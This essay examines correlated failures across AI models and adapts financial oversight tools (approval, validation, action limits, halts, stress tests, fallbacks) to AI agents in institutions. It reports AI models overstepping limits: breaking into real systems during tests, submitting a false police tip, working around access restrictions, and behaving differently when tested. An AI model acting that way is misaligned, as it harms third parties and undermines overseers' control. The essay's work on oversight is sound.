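When every lender rejects a good applicant, the harm to the applicant is the same whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on why the lenders all made the same mistake. If their models learned the same error from the same data, a different model might help. If the applicant is hard to judge, the lenders need better information.

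Strong evidence shows that models from different developers fail on the same cases more often than their accuracy alone would predict. An institution that uses a second model to catch the first one's errors is therefore relying on it too much if it hasn't measured how often the second model catches them. Copies of the same model are even less effective at checking each other. Research has not established that shared training is the main cause, or that errors generally become more alike as models improve. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

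### Training models to make different mistakes

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. They found that the answer depends on why the models fail.

Different models can make the same mistake when the data they share lack the necessary information. Suppose one in 1,000 good applicants belongs to a group that a model can recognise as creditworthy only from past examples. A random sample of 1,000 good applicants has a 37% chance of including no one from this group, and every model trained on such a sample may reject the whole group. With 7,000 good applicants, the chance of missing the group falls below 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for more data.

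Other errors depend on random choices during training. A developer can then train several models on the same data with different random choices, so that they err on different cases. The proof requires a method that is stable in another respect: if the random choices stay the same but the data change, its prediction for a given case should rarely change. Let q be one model's chance of error on that case, and s the chance that its prediction differs between two datasets. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √s of datasets, the chance that all k models are wrong is at most

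(2q + √s)^k

With q = 5%, s = 1% and three models, this is 0.8%, for at least 90% of datasets.

Such stable methods need a lot of data, so it is usually more efficient to train each model on a separate part of a larger dataset. If each part is as large as the original dataset, the chance that all k models are wrong is q^k, or about 0.01% in this example. If the total amount of data is fixed, each model trains on less and may be less accurate, but the chance that all of them are wrong can still fall.

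Separate data would not be enough to bring the share of good applicants rejected by all three lenders down to 0.1%, because the formula applies to each applicant individually and q is higher for some than for others. If self-employed applicants remain hard to judge, that share would still be 1.7%. The proofs also cover only yes-or-no decisions, and Cohen and colleagues leave for future work models that share pretrained components, such as products that different firms build on the same foundation model.

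## Which oversight practices carry over to advanced AI

Training models to make different mistakes can't remove every shared error, so institutions also need ways to catch the errors that remain. Seven practices from finance could help. Banks and exchanges developed most of them for programs with one narrow task, in markets where losses often show up within days and an exchange can cancel a bad trade. A general-purpose AI agent in a hospital or a benefits office has a much wider range of tasks, and some of its mistakes, such as a missed diagnosis, can't be undone.

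### Human approval

A person who approves an agent's actions needs time to examine them, information that didn't come from the agent, and enough authority to refuse. Time is the first of these to run short. If a city government's agent takes 2,000 actions a day, approving them all at 30 seconds each takes almost 17 hours, and 30 seconds is only long enough to read the agent's own summary. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in a June speech, *Agents of change*, that relying on a person to check every action "is unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026).

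People can also overrule a correct warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company looks for flawed training tasks, such as those that reward a model for cheating. Automated monitors flag suspicious tasks, and a person decides how to handle them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. By spring 2026, the company was also producing new tasks faster than it could vet them.

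These reviewers could see a warning, and an official who sees only an agent's fluent recommendation may well do worse. Anthropic gives no error rate for its reviewers, however, so its experience shows that the problem exists but not how large it is.

An institution can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in the work they check. If they catch 40 of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 69% and 91%, at least for errors like the planted ones. An institution that doesn't run such a test is overrelying on its reviewers as well as on the agent.

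Human approval still makes sense for the few actions that are hard to reverse. If 2% of the 2,000 actions are hard to reverse, one person can spend ten minutes on each of those 40 and finish within a working day. For the most serious of them, the reviewer should reach a view before seeing the agent's. Other controls have to cover the remaining 98%.

### Independent validation

Bank rules on model risk are designed for models that reviewers can examine and that stay the same until someone decides to change them. But the provider of a general-purpose agent holds the code and training data, and can change the model or its safeguards without asking its customers.

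Advanced AI agents are also hard to test because they handle a wide range of tasks. If an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that handles 500 tasks a day would make a serious error about every two days. The rate could be higher still if the test tasks don't resemble the real ones or if the agent treats them differently.

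Validation is useful only if a model behaves in real use as it did in tests, which may not be the case. Breeden cited evidence that some models behave differently in the two settings. If a model is careful only when it recognises a test, it will pass validation and then misbehave in real use.

The opposite confusion, mistaking a real system for a simulated one, has already caused harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's preliminary view was that the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real.

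That explanation is incomplete, because Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic tried a version of one transcript with stronger signs that the target was real. The model did so while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

An institution can validate a general-purpose model only for a specific job, using a particular version with particular instructions, tools and permissions. It can start by running the agent alongside staff without acting on the agent's decisions, then give the agent a small share of live cases. Mixing old cases with changed names into the live queue makes it harder for the agent to recognise the test. The contract should fix the version and require notice of any change, and the institution should repeat the tests after each change.

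A large bank may be able to negotiate such a contract, but a small school district probably can't. Breeden suggested that central banks draw on model testing by government AI security institutes, and smaller institutions could do the same. But a public test can't cover each institution's own instructions and tools, and everyone who relies on it is exposed to the problems it misses.

### Outcome monitoring without a market price

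A value-at-risk backtest can work with daily data because a trading desk learns by the evening whether it has lost money. A benefits office has no comparable daily figure, and people it wrongly refuses may never appeal. A lender doesn't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Detection can be slow even at a company that builds these systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US federal, state and local agencies. In July, Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting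 and reporting the tip "unacceptable", as The Business Times reported in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

Anthropic judged that the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact. They may have taken so long to find because no loss appeared in anyone's accounts.

One of the four break-ins took even longer to find. It happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. Its first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but did not include the set that contained this case. The company then ran a simple filter over roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the four known break-ins again and no others as serious.

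The result is reassuring, but finding four known cases is a weak test of a search method, because one that detects only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude was also reviewing Claude, and copies of a model are poor at catching one another's errors.

Complete records are therefore necessary, but someone also has to search them every day. Before the summer, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the fact.

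An institution has no market price to test an AI agent's decisions against, but it can check them in other ways. Staff can decide a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's answers and compare the results, although a disagreement doesn't show who was right. A lender can approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom the agent rejected and see who repays. A benefits office can't easily give money to people at random, but it can thoroughly reinvestigate a sample of its refusals. It can also tell people that an AI system made the decision and make appeals easy.

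### Hard limits on actions

Limits carry over better than most other practices because an institution can restrict what a model can do without understanding the model. A system outside the agent has to enforce them. Such a system would have stopped Knight Capital's orders almost at once, whatever the fault in the code. Similarly, an institution can give an agent an account that can't delete records or pay out more than a set amount.

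An AI agent differs from Knight's software in one important respect, which is that it may look for a way around a limit. Anthropic's October report groups the unintended actions into four kinds:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool that fetches web pages

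In most of these cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Listing the few actions an agent may take is therefore safer than listing the many it may not. Anthropic said in August that the July incidents had shown it was relying on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a program that detects attempts to escape, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

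Limits matter more for actions that nobody can undo. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, but a hospital can't undo an operation or recall a medical record once strangers have read it. A waiting period can make some of these actions reversible. For example, a benefits office could wait two days before sending any letter that stops a payment.

For the rest, the institution can limit the agent's speed. If an agent can take R irreversible actions a day, and an error takes D days to notice, then

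number of people harmed before anyone notices ≤ R × D

If the agent may stop payments to 20 people a day and the office takes ten working days to notice a fault, up to 200 people could wrongly lose their income. To keep that number to 50, the office must either cut the limit to five a day or find faults within two and a half days. The longer the office takes to find faults, the fewer payments it can let the agent stop each day, which removes part of the reason for using an agent.

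Some errors stay within every limit. An agent that gives a patient bad advice may not have done anything that its permissions forbid.

### Halts and kill switches

Halting an AI agent is useful if someone notices the fault in time and has the authority to act, and if stopping is safer than continuing. Any institution can meet the first two conditions with monitoring and a clear rule about who decides. It can then cut off the agent without the provider's help by cancelling its passwords and its access to the institution's systems.

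Whether stopping an AI system is safer than letting it run varies much more outside finance. After finding the actions on government websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That was a sensible precaution and caused little disruption, because evaluations can be postponed. Suspending a system used in an emergency department could harm patients who need immediate care.

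Suppose an agent decides 1,000 benefit claims a day and a fault makes it wrongly refuse 5% of them. If the office stops the agent, staff can decide only 300 claims a day, so stopping it prevents 50 wrong refusals a day but delays 700 decisions. Ignoring staff errors, stopping the agent is worthwhile only if a wrong refusal does at least 14 times as much harm as a delay. That seems plausible if the delay is two days, but not if it is two months.

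The office can improve this trade-off by stopping the agent in stages. It can first stop the agent from refusing claims but let it keep approving them, and continue paying existing claimants what they received last month. A hospital could return to its earlier triage rules if staff still know how to use them. Both institutions have to choose the safe state before the fault occurs.

Breeden suggested that regulators might need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In a December 2025 report, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, also proposed stronger circuit breakers, and called for AI providers and users to bear some of the risk. Having to pay for part of the damage gives providers a reason to find faults early,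 but perhaps also a reason not to disclose them.

Halting all traders would follow the tested design of existing circuit breakers, although the evidence that these help is mixed. Halting only AI agents would be riskier because, if agents become important market makers, it would remove many of the buyers. Many buyers also disappeared in the flash crash, when trading firms paused their own systems. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

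### System-wide stress tests

A test of one institution can't show what happens when many react together. A system-wide test needs a common scenario, a record of who depends on which provider, and several rounds in which participants respond to one another. The Bank of England has run such exercises with financial firms, and Breeden argued that AI makes them more important.

Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests and accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026) rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter dated 1 April. The letter said that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests and studying whether trading agents would herd. It also said that firms did not yet appear to use advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole financial system, though this could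 change quickly.

By November, the Bank of England sounded more concerned. It said in its stability report that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of interacting agents, and that AI was tying financial firms more closely together through shared technologies and providers. These are stronger arguments for a joint test than for another review of each firm's policies.

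International work is at an earlier stage. On 10 June the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. A week later, the leaders of the G7 countries asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's risks further.

Supervisors can test an AI agent in a way they can't test a fund manager, by running copies of it through a hundred simulated crises with the firm's real instructions and limits. The results would still be doubtful if the model behaves differently in tests, and they would go out of date whenever the provider changed the model.

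Hospitals, councils and schools generally lack a supervisor with the Bank's powers and data. A health ministry could start by recording which models each hospital uses and for which decisions, then ask each hospital what it would do if a model failed. The answers would show whether several hospitals plan to send their patients to the same neighbouring hospital.

### Fallback when a provider fails

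A good fallback doesn't fail for the same reason as the main system, and staff have practised using it. In June 2026, many organisations had only a few hours' notice to find out what fallbacks they had.

Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company disabled both models for every customer in order to comply. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but disputed that the danger was serious.

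Most users immediately fell back to an older model from the same company. Running sessions ended in errors and new requests went to models such as Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Executive Brief's *US export order shuts off Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Companies that had been using Mythos to find security flaws had to cut that work short. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban. These accounts don't include the number of customers who moved to another developer.

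When Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, Anthropic had added safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Within days, users complained of blocked biology questions and tighter restrictions on coding, and Anthropic confirmed that some routine coding tasks would also go to Opus 4.8. An institution that had validated Fable 5 in June would have needed to test it again and record which model answered each request.

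The episode was a mild test of institutions' dependence on Anthropic. Few institutions can have built important services on Fable 5, which had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working. An order against the whole company would have removed those models too. Military contractors had already faced something close to this in February, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and they could no longer use its products.

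A second provider helps, but perhaps less than it seems. The US government also required a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release, so two American providers share a political risk even if they have no computers or models in common. Running a downloadable model on its own machines protects an institution from sudden withdrawal by a provider. In June, Breeden estimated that such models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. She also warned that people can breach their safeguards, and the institution would have to maintain the model itself.

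UK oversight of critical suppliers is aimed at a different part of the problem, the risk that a supplier's failure or disruption poses to the financial system. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. The government had designated none in April but has since chosen four large technology companies, not including Anthropic or OpenAI. Even if Anthropic had been chosen, British supervisors could not have prevented the June withdrawal, because the company's systems were working and a foreign government had ordered it to switch them off.

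Breeden therefore raised more demanding options, though with cyberattacks in mind. Key firms might need completely separate backup systems, or the ability to rebuild their core systems quickly from scratch. Institutions might also take over one another's basic functions, as in a Ukrainian banking programme launched in 2022. This last option would also suit hospitals and benefits offices, provided the institution taking over doesn't depend on the same model.

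### A plan for ten lenders

Suppose ten lenders each receive 200 personal loan applications per working day, 160 of them from people who would repay. Six lenders run their agents on provider A's model and four on provider B's. Each agent approves about 150 applications a day, for an average of $5,000 each, and rejects 50, including 10% of those from people who would repay. These figures are invented to show how the practices would work together and what they would cost.

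**Limits.** Each lender's payment system blocks payouts above $850,000 a day unless a manager approves them. Payouts normally total $750,000 a day, and an agent that approved everyone would reach $1 million, so the limit would stop it before the end of the day. The payment limit doesn't prevent wrongful rejections, so the agent also may reject no more than 70 people a day without involving a loan officer. Payments and rejection letters go out the next morning, so the lender has a night to withdraw a faulty batch.

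**Monitoring.** Every day, each lender mixes 50 old applications from people who repaid their loans into its agent's queue, with the names changed. Suppose provider A then updates its model, and the share of good applicants it rejects rises from 10% to 12%. The table compares a lender that watches only its own results with six that pool theirs. In both cases, the lenders act once extra rejections reach three standard deviations.

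| | One lender alone | Six lenders together |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests per day | 50 | 300 |
| Rejections expected before the update | 5 | 30 |
| Rejections expected after it | 6 | 36 |
| Standard deviation | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| Working days until the lenders act, on average | 41 | 7 |
| Extra good applicants rejected at all six by then | about 790 | about 130 |

When the six lenders pool their results, their dependence on one model becomes an advantage, because they are all collecting evidence about the same fault. Each must test the model on different old applications, since six copies of a model will probably give the same answer to the same case. To avoid problems with competition law, the lenders send only their error counts to an independent body, never prices or customers' names.

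The hidden tests cover only the kinds of people who received loans in the past. Each lender therefore also lends up to $1,000 a day to one rejected applicant, chosen at random from those who could afford the repayments. Even if none of the 250 loans made this way each year were repaid, the lender would lose at most $250,000, or about 0.13% of what it lends. The results take a year to arrive, so the lender can use them to correct the agent slowly, but not to catch problems quickly.

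A rejected applicant can ask for a second opinion from the other provider's model. The six lenders that use provider A's model wrongly reject 96 people a day. If the two models' errors were independent, provider B's model would approve 86 of them. But if the hidden tests show that provider B's model also rejects 60% of the good applicants whom provider A's model rejects, it would approve only 38. Loan officers should therefore handle appeals when both models reject an applicant, and ask for information that neither model used.

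**Halting.** When the pooled alarm sounds, the agents at the six lenders lose the power to decide, but the lenders stay open. If they closed, their 1,200 daily applicants would turn to the other four lenders, raising the workload at each from 200 applications a day to 500. At each of the six, a simple scoring equation settles the clearest 100 cases a day, and five loan officers decide 20 each. In normal times, these officers handle appeals and a random sample of cases, which keeps them in practice.

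If provider A withdraws its model without notice, three of the six lenders using it switch to provider B, whose model they test every month. The other three use the equation and their loan officers. A fault in provider B's model would then affect seven lenders, instead of all ten if all six had switched. Each of the six would probably prefer to switch, because an agent is cheaper than loan officers, so the supervisor has to set the order in which lenders switch in advance and rotate it.

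**Stress tests.** In a yearly exercise, the supervisor removes provider A for 12 working days, the length of the June withdrawal. A lender that had quietly cut its loan officers from five to three would fall 40 applications behind each day, reaching 480 by the end. In a second exercise, the supervisor sends lenders forged payslips that both models accept as genuine. The lenders respond over several rounds, so the supervisor can see whether those that tighten their checks simply push the forgers towards the others.

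The supervisor also has to test how the lending would hold up in a recession. The old applications come from people who repaid, mostly in good years, and the random loans can't show how borrowers would behave in a downturn that hasn't happened. Both models and all fifty loan officers could be too optimistic in the same way. The lenders can't detect that error in advance, so they need enough capital to survive it and a limit on total lending that no agent can raise.
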